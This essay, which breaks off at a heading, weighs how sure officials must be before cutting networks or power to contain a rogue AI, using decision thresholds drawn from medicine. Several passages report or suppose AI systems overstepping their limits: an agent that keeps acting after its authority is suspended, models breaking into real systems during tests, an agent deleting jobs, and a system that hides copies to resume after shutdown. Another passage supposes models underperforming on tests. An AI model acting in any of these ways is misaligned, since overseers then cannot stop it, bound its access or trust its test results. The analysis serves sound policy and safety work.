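# How Sure to Be Before Ordering Drastic Containment of an AI System

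## What is being decided, and what verification means

Drastic containment means measures against an AI system that also do great harm to people and services far beyond it. Researchers have proposed some measures of this kind for an AI system outside human control. Cutting a country's networks might keep such a system from spreading, but it would also disrupt payments, traffic control and emergency services. Shutting down power would disrupt even more. Whether anyone should order these measures depends on how bad the threat is and how good the evidence is that it exists. The papers that set out the measures mostly do not address the evidence.

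The decision would probably begin with advisers telling a senior official that an AI system may be running where neither its developer nor anyone else can stop it. Their evidence is incomplete. It might be unusual traffic between data centres, or copies of a model on servers whose owners never installed it. The advisers want approval to disconnect a region, or the whole country, within hours. If the official agrees and no such system exists, the disconnection harms the country for no benefit. If the official waits for better evidence and the system is real, it may have spread too far for disconnection to work by the time that evidence arrives. Even if the warning is correct, disconnection might not stop the system at all.

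Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls planning for this moment a nascent field and dates the most relevant work to the past year.

### Loss of control, detection and verification

Gruetzemacher uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He takes the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under this definition, an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) that breaks its rules for an afternoon until its operator switches it off has misbehaved, but nobody has lost control of it.

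Other definitions require much less. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no consensus. They cite a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition covers a system that acts contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes many ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues worry that the lack of agreement will encourage people to raise false alarms over lesser events, and that the public will then dismiss the real danger as speculation.

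Their remedy is a scale with two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it with difficulty. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An adviser who says "we have lost control" could therefore mean a fault that one company will fix within hours or a system that nobody can stop, so the official should ask which one the adviser means.

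A rogue AI is a system responsible for a loss of control, a usage taken from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND. The term applies whatever the system's motive, so a system that pursues a badly specified task and that nobody can stop is as rogue as one that schemes to survive. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece published in Eurasia Review in October 2026, applies a similar idea to military operations. It argues that control of an operation has failed once the people accountable for it can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain the system's actions in the time they have, whatever the system may have intended. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent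 keeps issuing changes through another service.

That test has the advantage that an operator could run it quickly, but it establishes only that one operation has escaped one chain of command. An official thinking about national networks needs to know whether anyone can still control the system.

Gruetzemacher divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, an order close to the one cybersecurity teams already follow. Detection means noticing the first sign that something may be wrong. Verification establishes whether the threat is real, what it is and how far it extends. Response begins with containment, which stops an AI system from acting or spreading by cutting off what it runs on or connects to. Response then removes the threat itself, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. Recovery repairs the damage, including the damage caused by containment.

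Verification can catch a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no threat, before anyone acts on it. It cannot help with a miss, which is a threat that produces no warning, because investigators have nothing to start from. Verification can also fail if investigators dismiss a true warning or confirm it too late.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment by how much critical infrastructure it disturbs.

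| Class | What the incident warrants | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No serious restriction of critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, switching off at most one facility |
| 1 | Serious restriction of critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting or segmenting networks, disabling autonomous robots |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and industrial production |

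He admits that the boundaries are unclear, but he intends the classes to differ by roughly an order of magnitude in severity. He also expects a jump between Class 0 and Class 1. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably copied itself widely or is acting together with others, so a measure designed for two or three data centres would rarely fit. The extent of the threat therefore matters from the outset, because an official who finds that a system has left one building could go from handling a local nuisance to ordering a national measure in a single step.

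A Class 1 order needs more than solid proof that a rogue AI exists, because cutting off clusters and networks works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher wants them to validate this, since a sophisticated system may have moved onto consumer devices.

He expects Class 2 to have side effects on billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, and he considers it near certain that a rapid shutdown would do catastrophic harm. He would reserve Class 2 for the imminent disempowerment of humanity. He writes that the decision requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and the highest level of political authorisation. Because a false positive would do so much damage, he generally prefers escalatory measures, which somebody orders deliberately, to circuit breakers, which trigger automatically. In a footnote he warns that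 such verification may not come quickly, so he suggests that Class 2 makes more sense as a final measure.

Gruetzemacher does not try to say what extremely high-confidence verification would consist of. He places detection and verification outside the scope of his paper, though he calls both crucial and lists their absence among its most obvious limitations. He remarks in passing that considering only catastrophic incidents may make verification substantially easier in a significant number of cases, but also that some losses of control could unfold faster than humans can make decisions and be very hard to detect in time.

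Both remarks could be right, about different moments. A system that has seized power stations is hard to overlook, even if investigators still argue about who controls it. But Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system escapes and before it has built up redundant copies. During that window the system still depends on identifiable computers, so containment has a good chance of working with limited disruption. There may also be very little visible damage at that stage, so convincing evidence would tend to arrive after the less disruptive measures had stopped working.

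His view that response should work well even where detection and verification work poorly is harder to accept. It is reasonable enough for Class 0, since an operator who wrongly isolates a data centre can reconnect it. It is hard to see how it could hold for Class 2, where he himself asks for near certainty.

His rule for moving up a class is that containment becomes warranted, roughly, when the damage from the incident reaches the order of magnitude of the damage that containment would do. The rule leaves out the chance that the threat is not real. To account for that chance, the official needs an action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which taking a measure is expected to do less harm than not taking it.

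### What the costliest options would damage

In a RAND paper that Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed, Vermeer looks more closely at three extreme options: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the use of AI tools against the rogue system. He chose them because each might reach the whole globe and the United States might conceivably carry it out alone, at short notice.

The pulse would come from nuclear warheads detonated at high altitude, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of them. Vermeer expects massive collateral damage, especially to the electricity supply. He also warns that without prior communication, other nuclear powers would see something that looks exactly like a pre-emptive strike and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. How well the pulse would work against the AI system is highly uncertain, because ordinary building materials weaken it, large computing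 facilities may be better protected than most buildings, and nobody can learn the true effect without setting one off. If the system survived on shielded hardware or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it.

An internet shutdown would disrupt industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions. Vermeer expects that a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being, with the extent depending on which functions failed and for how long. He also doubts that any one country could shut the internet down. It has few true central points of failure, many of the organisations that run it are outside American jurisdiction, and a capable AI might find routes that human users would not. A successful shutdown would hinder or contain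 the AI but not remove it, and the people removing it would have to coordinate offline.

AI tools would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown. Vermeer describes programs that multiply and use up the computing power on which the rogue system depends ("digital vermin"), and others that hunt the system down and delete it. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they remain highly speculative and share some of the rogue system's dangers. A program sent to delete the rogue system may need more freedom to succeed than tight human control allows, and with that freedom it might escape control too. Vermeer treats a kill switch in the digital vermin as optional, partly because the rogue system could find and use it. If the alarm were false, releasing digital vermin would let them spread through healthy machines and use up their computing power.

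Vermeer's analysis starts after the official's difficulty would be over. He assumes that a rogue AI is, or is likely to become, globally distributed, and that somebody has already determined it to be a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. He doesn't say who determined this or from what evidence. Even with these assumptions, he concludes that the conditions for success would be difficult to meet.

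That conclusion limits what verification can do. If a shutdown has one chance in ten of stopping the system, confirming that the system exists doesn't improve those odds. The official therefore has to assess the measure as well as the threat. Vermeer's condition for using the pulse is that people know it would hurt the AI's ability to threaten them more than their own ability to keep responding.

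### Whether anyone has set a threshold

A few months before Vermeer's paper appeared, Somani, Friedman and colleagues, also at RAND, reviewed how prepared governments and companies were in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They reported "no clear thresholds" for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited independent validation, and Somani and colleagues noted that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

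That was in July 2025. By late November 2026 the gap had narrowed, mostly on the companies' side. On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as including severity scoring and definitions of near-misses and control incidents. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

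The practices are voluntary, and an event can count as an incident even if it is far less serious than a loss of control. An unauthorised financial transaction can qualify. "Uninstructed" excludes an agent that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions, so a company must know something about who is behind an event before it can apply the label. The definition may help a developer recognise trouble early, but it gives a government little guidance on when to cut off a network.

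Proposed laws come closer to that decision. The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill of July 23, would require certain companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. A draft dated ten days earlier would have the responsible Secretary consider graduated measures that apply on "evidence of a credible risk". In November, California and members of Congress proposed further emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that these proposals leave their triggers undefined and notes that none is yet law.

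Writers outside government have suggested different kinds of triggers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous model capabilities would trigger a heightened response. Such a threshold concerns what a model can do in a test, so a model can cross it without anything having escaped. A framework on the forum LessWrong, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, is closer to the official's problem. It lists a few conditions that should trigger immediate escalation, including loss of developer control and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the files that make up the model). Escalation would begin without waiting for confirmed harm because the time to intervene is short.

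By contrast, the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 commentary on state governors, opposes emergency powers without objective, verifiable findings. It would not accept a laboratory's internal warning unless someone independent had examined it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two kinds of response carry different risks. Alerting other governments does little harm if the alarm is false, while suspending laws or commandeering property does a great deal, so it makes sense to require less proof for an alert.

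RAND's finding still appears to hold for drastic containment. Severity scores and lists of conditions have begun to define how bad an incident must be. The phrase "credible risk" in the draft House bill comes closest to a rule for how sure the official must be that the incident is real, but that phrase alone could cover a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

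## How sure one must be: weighing cost, stakes and the chance of success

How sure the official has to be depends on how much harm the measure does, how much harm the threat would do, and how likely the measure is to work. A suspicion strong enough to justify isolating a data centre could be too weak to justify shutting off a country's power, so no single percentage could replace the phrase "credible risk" for every measure.

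Doctors make a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis and the treatment is itself harmful. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when they think it not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start. For each treatment, there is some probability of disease at which treating and not treating look equally good. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls this the therapeutic threshold and notes that it falls when withholding treatment would harm the patient more. The action threshold applies the same idea to containment.

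### Deriving the action threshold

Let C be the harm that containment does, and L the loss if people leave a real threat alone. Let e be the chance that containment prevents that loss, and p the probability that the threat is real. C and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

If the official orders containment, the country suffers C whether or not the threat is real. With probability p the threat is real, and containment then fails with probability 1 − e, so the country suffers L as well. The expected harm of acting is therefore C + p(1 − e)L. The expected harm of doing nothing is pL. Acting is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

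**p > C/(eL)**

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The product eL is the harm that containment would prevent, on average, if the threat were real. The official incurs C whether or not the threat is real, but gains eL only if it is, which has probability p.

Medical researchers use the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets the threshold for treatment at the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the harm of the disease. It also allows for a patient who minds the harms of treatment more, or less, than the harms of disease. Similarly, an official who thinks a death caused by their own order is twice as bad as a death caused by an AI system would have to double the threshold. The formula doesn't settle the moral question of whether a government ought to weigh deaths that way.

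Hypothetical figures show how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose a real threat would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody contained it.

| Measure | Harm done (C) | Chance of success (e) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one facility | 1 | 0.8 | 0.125% |
| Cutting a national network | 200 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Shutting down infrastructure | 600 | 0.5 | 120% |
| Shutting down infrastructure, with a better chance of success | 600 | 0.9 | 67% |

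Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI system, so the percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. The differences between the percentages matter more than their exact values. If advisers put the probability of a real threat at 10%, the official should isolate the facility but leave the network connected. These decisions are consistent because the same evidence can be strong enough to justify one measure but not the other.

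The formula also quantifies what Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class leaves out. His rule would allow containment roughly when L equals C. At that point the threshold is 1/e, which is above 100% unless containment is certain to work. If the threat has a 50% chance of being real and containment has a 50% chance of working, L has to be more than four times C before acting makes sense. The rule therefore errs towards acting too readily, even as the rough guide he intends.

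Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss, which is an easy mistake to make with thresholds. Suppose advisers see a 50% chance that a system is running outside anyone's control, and a 10% chance that such a system would do 1,000 units of harm (otherwise it would do none). The official can set p at 50% and L at 100, or define the threat as a system that will do the full harm and set p at 5% and L at 1,000. Either way the expected loss is 50, and cutting the network would prevent only half of that, 25 units, at a cost of 200. But an official who hears "50%" from one adviser and "1,000" from another, and multiplies them, will get an expected loss of 500, conclude that the cut prevents 250 units, and go ahead. This could easily happen with loss of control, since some definitions of it include catastrophe and others cover ordinary faults.

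### When the remedy might not work

A threshold of 120% means that the shutdown would not be justified even if the official were certain that the system existed. In that case, shutting down infrastructure would prevent 500 units of harm on average and cause 600. Further confirmation of the threat would therefore not change the decision. It could change only if the shutdown became more likely to work, if it did less harm, or if the threat turned out to be worse than assumed.

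People tend to confuse the two kinds of confidence, perhaps because alarming evidence makes any strong response feel justified. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates them for AI systems that organisations deploy. To get the expected loss, he multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the severity of that harm. He asks for separate evidence on each factor. Logs of an agent misbehaving are evidence about the first, while evidence about the second comes from testing the controls when a failure has already happened. He would give a safeguard no credit until somebody has shown that it works under realistic conditions. Nobody has validated his proposed framework, though this part of it relies only on the ordinary rules of probability.

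Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give an example from a much more ordinary setting, in which software monitors an AI agent, predicts whether it will fail, and restarts it if so. A monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the restarted attempt succeeds. Suppose, for example, that the agent would succeed half the time if left alone. Out of 100 attempts, the monitor correctly flags 45 of the 50 failures and wrongly flags 5 of the 50 successes. If restarts never work, the 5 good attempts are lost and nothing is gained. If restarts work 80% of the time, they rescue 36 of the failures and lose only 1 of the successes.

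They then looked for the benefit in 194 real runs of coding agents on 19 software problems. One model appeared to gain 2.29 points from restarts at a certain stage, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. A second model lost 42.29 points. None of the 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing met their standard for recommending either. They were testing a simple remedy in experiments they could easily repeat, whereas an official estimating e for a national disconnection would have no trials to draw on.

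The official can ask whether the conditions for success are in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several for AI activity spread across many systems. People must be able to observe the activity and identify its source, someone must have real authority to intervene, and it must be possible to interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. If one of these conditions is clearly missing, e is probably low, however strong the evidence of the threat. The paper also stresses that decision-makers should understand which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. Damage already done therefore doesn't belong in L, even if it is the most vivid part of the advisers' briefing.

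Containment also has to last. Gruetzemacher describes a system that spreads pieces of its weights across consumer devices before anyone cuts it off, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. The country would then have borne the full cost of the shutdown and only postponed the loss. So e should be the chance that containment and the later removal of the system both succeed. C can also be higher than planned, because Gruetzemacher expects that authorities may be unable to tell which infrastructure the system depends on and may have to disrupt it indiscriminately.

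Preparation, by contrast, lowers the threshold for action. Gruetzemacher argues for backup power and reserves of food and medicine, partly because leaders will be readier to act if they know the country can withstand a shutdown. If such preparations cut the harm of an infrastructure shutdown from 600 to 300, the threshold at e = 0.5 would drop from 120% to 60%. Good evidence could then justify a shutdown that no evidence could have justified before. No investigation during the emergency could have the same effect.

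### Acting now or waiting for a test

The official usually has a third option, which is to investigate further before deciding. If the threat is not real, this lets the country avoid C altogether, but the system may spread in the meantime and make containment less likely to work.

Suppose a conclusive test is available, and that the chance of successful containment falls from e₀ to e₁ while the official waits for the result. The official will then act only if the threat is real. Waiting has an expected harm of p[C + (1 − e₁)L], compared with C + p(1 − e₀)L for acting at once. Waiting is better when:

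**p(e₀ − e₁)L < (1 − p)C**

The left side is what the country loses by acting later against a real threat, and the right side is what it saves by not acting against a false one. In the national network example, with p = 0.5, C = 200, L = 1,000 and e₀ = 0.5, the right side is 100.

| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 |
| Cut the network now | 450 |
| Wait for the test, with the chance of success falling to 0.4 | 400 |
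| Wait for the test, with the chance of success falling to 0.25 | 475 |

The break-even point is a 0.3 chance of success after the delay. If the delay lowers the chance to 0.4, the official should wait. If it lowers it to 0.25, the official should cut the network now, even if the evidence gives no more than an even chance that the threat is real. A probability above the action threshold therefore shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and waiting may still be better.

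Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out this three-way choice for doctors. The doctor withholds treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above an upper one, and tests only if it is in between. For the network, suppose that the test does 10 units of harm, because investigators must interrupt some services to search for the system, and that the delay lowers the chance of success to 0.4. The official should then test if the probability is between 5% and about 63%. Below 5% the search isn't worth the harm it does, and above 63% the delay does more harm than the test can prevent.

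*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. This limits how long an investigation can usefully take. Once the chance of success has fallen below 0.2, cutting the network would prevent less than 200 units of harm even if the threat were certain. A report that arrives later cannot justify the disconnection, though it may matter for other decisions.

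There is little direct evidence on how fast the chance of success falls with delay. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective, and they question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how quickly agents act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare the problem to closing borders in a pandemic. Closure is most effective, and so most justifiable, before anyone has complete information. If governments wait until they have it, the disease may have spread too far for closure to help.

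The comparison is fair, but it supports acting early only where delay reduces the chance of success. Watching a system for a day may carry little risk if it is confined to a few known computers, but not if it is copying itself every hour. Smaller measures may also slow the decline in the chance of success. If isolating a few suspect facilities kept that chance at 0.4 during the test, instead of letting it drop to 0.25, the expected harm from the best available choice would fall from 450 units to 400, though the isolation itself would add a few units. Such measures are often likely to be better than either cutting the network immediately or waiting.

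All of this assumes a conclusive test. In practice, a test would only raise or lower p, by an amount that depends on the result's likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the result is if the threat is real than if it is not). An inconclusive test is less useful, so the inequality somewhat overstates the case for waiting.

### If humanity's survival is at stake

The notional L of 1,000 is only five times the harm of cutting the network. Someone who thinks a rogue AI could kill everyone, or permanently take power away from humanity, will say L should be far larger. At L = 1,000,000, the threshold for cutting the network falls from 40% to 0.04%, and the threshold for shutting down infrastructure, at e = 0.5, falls from 120% to 0.12%. As L grows without limit, both thresholds approach zero, so almost any suspicion would seem to be enough to justify either measure.

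In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle behind this argument, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

But Price is writing about when to take a risk seriously. He is criticizing a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed worries about an AI doomsday. Taking such a worry seriously requires some research and attention, so C is very small and a very low bar is right. One of his own examples shows that the bar rises when C is large. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts accept some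 false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. Both set their bar according to the harm their errors would do. A national shutdown resembles the court's decision at least as much as the emergency room's.

That leaves the arithmetic to deal with, since a large enough L will still overwhelm any fixed C.

### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed it in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where he pointed out that a short description can specify an enormous payoff, so the size of the payoff can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal an immense reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal considers the claim extremely improbable, but he sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so the mugger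 can promise enough to outweigh the low probability, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses a calculation by Bostrom, who estimated that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom concluded that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than saving a hundred billion times a billion lives. Tarsney objects that, by this reasoning, people should give up enormous good in the present for a chance of success that is practically zero. Applied to containment, the same reasoning would justify shutting down a whole country's infrastructure to prevent a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely.

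One reply to the existential argument is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. To use a threshold of 0.04%, the official would have to tell a probability of 0.04% from one of 0.004%. Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons why the usual methods of risk modelling fail here: analysts have no established way to break a loss of control into quantifiable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. An official could do the same. If estimates on this scale are mostly noise, the most alarming ones are the most likely to be too high, and the official should lower them.

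Price argues that experts' probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but that people still have to use them when they cannot avoid a choice. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The managers' figure was far too low. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to look for better evidence, not to treat a small probability as zero.

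A firmer response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cut-off but concedes that some arbitrariness remains. Cut-offs give odd results when there are many alarms. An official who ignored everything below 0.1% would ignore a hundred unrelated alarms at 0.05% each, even though there would be nearly a 5% chance that at least one was real.

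Going too far in this direction also causes problems. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) addresses the related question of how to choose when one is unsure which moral theory is right. It describes fanaticism as too much sensitivity to stakes and too little to credence (how strongly one believes each theory). One remedy it examines is to follow the median verdict, which lets a theory with more than 50% credence outweigh all the others, however high the stakes are according to them. The equivalent for containment would be to act only when the threat is more likely than not. That rule would protect the official from the mugger, but it would also make the official disregard a 49% chance of extinction.

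Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance instead. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to do as well as or better than any given level of outcome, and more likely for at least one level. On its own, this rule would rarely settle a decision about drastic containment. A shutdown makes serious harm certain but the worst outcome less likely, so neither shutting down nor holding off dominates the other.

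The objection from tiny probabilities seems right about alarms supported only by the size of the stakes, but it doesn't apply to an alarm that good evidence gives a 5% or 20% chance of being true. Defenders of the existential argument often say that their probabilities are in that range. Price writes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a figure near 10% for existential risk from AI over the next hundred years, while expressly rejecting arguments like Pascal's wager. But those are probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe at some time, by some route. The probability the official needs, that today's strange traffic between data centres comes from such a system, could be far lower, and only evidence about the traffic can raise it.

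### Containment that could itself end in catastrophe

I find nothing in the unlimited-stakes argument that accounts for the possibility of a catastrophe on the other side.

In the argument, L grows while C stays fixed, as if a shutdown could do only a limited amount of ordinary harm. That is doubtful for the most drastic measures, because Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation.

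Let q be the chance that containment causes an existential catastrophe when the threat is not real. Let e now be the chance that containment saves humanity from a real threat, after allowing for the ways in which containment might itself go wrong. If survival is the only thing that counts, acting rescues humanity with probability pe and destroys it with probability (1 − p)q. Acting is better when:

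**p > q/(q + e)**

L has dropped out of the formula, so raising the stakes further does not change the threshold. If containment has a 50% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the threshold is about 2%. If those chances are 10% and 5%, it is 33%. Neither threshold is near zero, and the official would need real evidence to reach either.

A defender of the existential argument can answer that q is a guess, and that it is negligible for many measures. This is a good answer for isolating a facility and probably for a short regional disconnection. It is much weaker for a long power loss across a continent, and it hardly works for the pulse.

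*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that whatever makes the mugger's story slightly more credible also makes other unlikely stories more credible, such as that he is an evil tempter whose offer will do harm. An alarming message about a rogue AI might likewise come from someone who wants the country to disconnect itself. If the official has only the message, the possibility that it is true and the possibility that it is a trick may roughly cancel out. Technical evidence that the sender could not have faked would favour one of them.

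Appeals to precaution run into the same difficulty. Kolt and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as support for intervening before anyone has conclusively established a risk, and they report the common criticism that it fails a cost-benefit test. They reply that when a risk spreads quickly, the harm from delay multiplies, while the harm from early intervention only adds up. This defence is convincing for measures like their example, requiring extra guardrails after interim test results. But the harm from a national shutdown can also multiply. Kolt and colleagues themselves mention power failures that cause internet failures, which then cause further power failures. Precaution therefore strongly supports early measures with limited side effects, but gives much weaker support to drastic ones.

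### Repeated false alarms

A low threshold also has to be workable as a standing rule. At a threshold of 0.04%, the official would cut the network on evidence that is mistaken 2,499 times out of 2,500. No country could follow such a rule, even though its expected harm and benefit are equal. The 2,500 disconnections, at 200 units each, would do 500,000 units of harm, which is what one disconnection prevents on average when the threat is real and L is a million.

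*RESCUE* (2026) calculates a limit of this kind for monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. The limit is a break-even rate of false alarms, equal to the cost saved by stopping real failures early divided by the extra cost of each false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. Above that rate, acting on the monitor's alarms is worse than never intervening. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would have such a limit.

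For containment, the tolerable number of false alarms per real threat is (eL − C)/C. With the original L of 1,000, this number is 799 for isolating a facility and 1.5 for cutting the national network. For shutting down infrastructure with a 90% chance of success, it is 0.5, or one false alarm for every two real threats.

These numbers hold only if the tenth disconnection is like the first, which is unlikely. After several false alarms, companies would build connections that bypass the switch and operators would hesitate to obey, so e would fall. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.05, every threshold would rise tenfold. Businesses that had survived one disconnection might not survive the next, which would raise C.

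Accidental alarms serious enough to raise the question may be rare, as the usual answer assumes, and people may tolerate one mistaken disconnection in a decade. Deliberate alarms are less likely to be rare, because a government known to disconnect itself on a faint suspicion gives its enemies an easy way to make it do so. Russell's dialogue is about planning for future muggings, and the official has the same reason to set a threshold in advance, for all the alarms that the rule is likely to attract.

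## Confirming that an uncontrolled system is present

An action threshold is useful only to an official who has some estimate of p, the probability that the threat is real. Advisers have to build that estimate from traffic records, access logs and complaints, most of which usually have ordinary explanations. They also have more than one thing to establish:

- an AI system is running;
- it is outside authorised control, so neither its developer nor the owners of the machines can stop it by ordinary means;
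- it can do the harm that people fear;
- it has spread to places that investigators have identified.

Evidence that a system is running and that no authorised person can stop it bears on p. Evidence of what the system can do bears on L, the loss from leaving it alone, and evidence of where it has spread bears mostly on e, the chance that containment works. An adviser may be nearly certain about one of these and know almost nothing about the others.

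Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the evidence was uneven in this way. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. The transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) establish that a system was running, that it went beyond what anyone had authorised, and that it could break into computers. But Anthropic found that each incident involved a single model instance, which never tried to coordinate with others. An official told only that an AI system had broken into outside computers might have imagined something much worse.

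### Signs and their ordinary causes

Six kinds of evidence are likely to reach the official, and each has causes other than a rogue AI.

| Evidence | What it could show | Other causes of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained use of computing power | Something is running | A customer's new workload, a forgotten job, a thief mining cryptocurrency |
| Access to model weights, or copies on unfamiliar servers | A copy could be running elsewhere | A backup, a move between data centres, theft by a person |
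| Unusual network traffic | The system is communicating, and with which machines | Software updates, web crawlers, a human intruder |
| Passwords or access keys in unexpected use | The system has access that nobody gave it | Staff sharing an account, a permission set wrongly, a stolen key |
| Transcripts of a model's work | What the system did and can do | Safety tests, role-play, a model's mistaken account of its own actions |
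| Reports from victims | Harm has occurred, and where | Human attackers, ordinary software failure |

Some of these alternative causes occurred at Anthropic within a few months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key in April that let them use Anthropic's models for about two weeks. Someone who saw only that the key was being used unexpectedly might have suspected a model, but people were using it.

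Transcripts can mislead too. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. When the company found out, it had another model check everything typed in that period. The check flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. About 95% of the flags therefore came from the company's own people or from deliberate tests, and none led to a confirmed threat.

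Reports of damage are harder to dismiss, but they may not establish what happened. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an AI agent inside Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of it from the deletion itself rather than from their monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did.

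If investigators know which model they are dealing with, they can use capability tests to assess whether it could cause the feared harm. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and could perform below their real ability in them. If so, a high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it cannot.

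### What one alarm is worth

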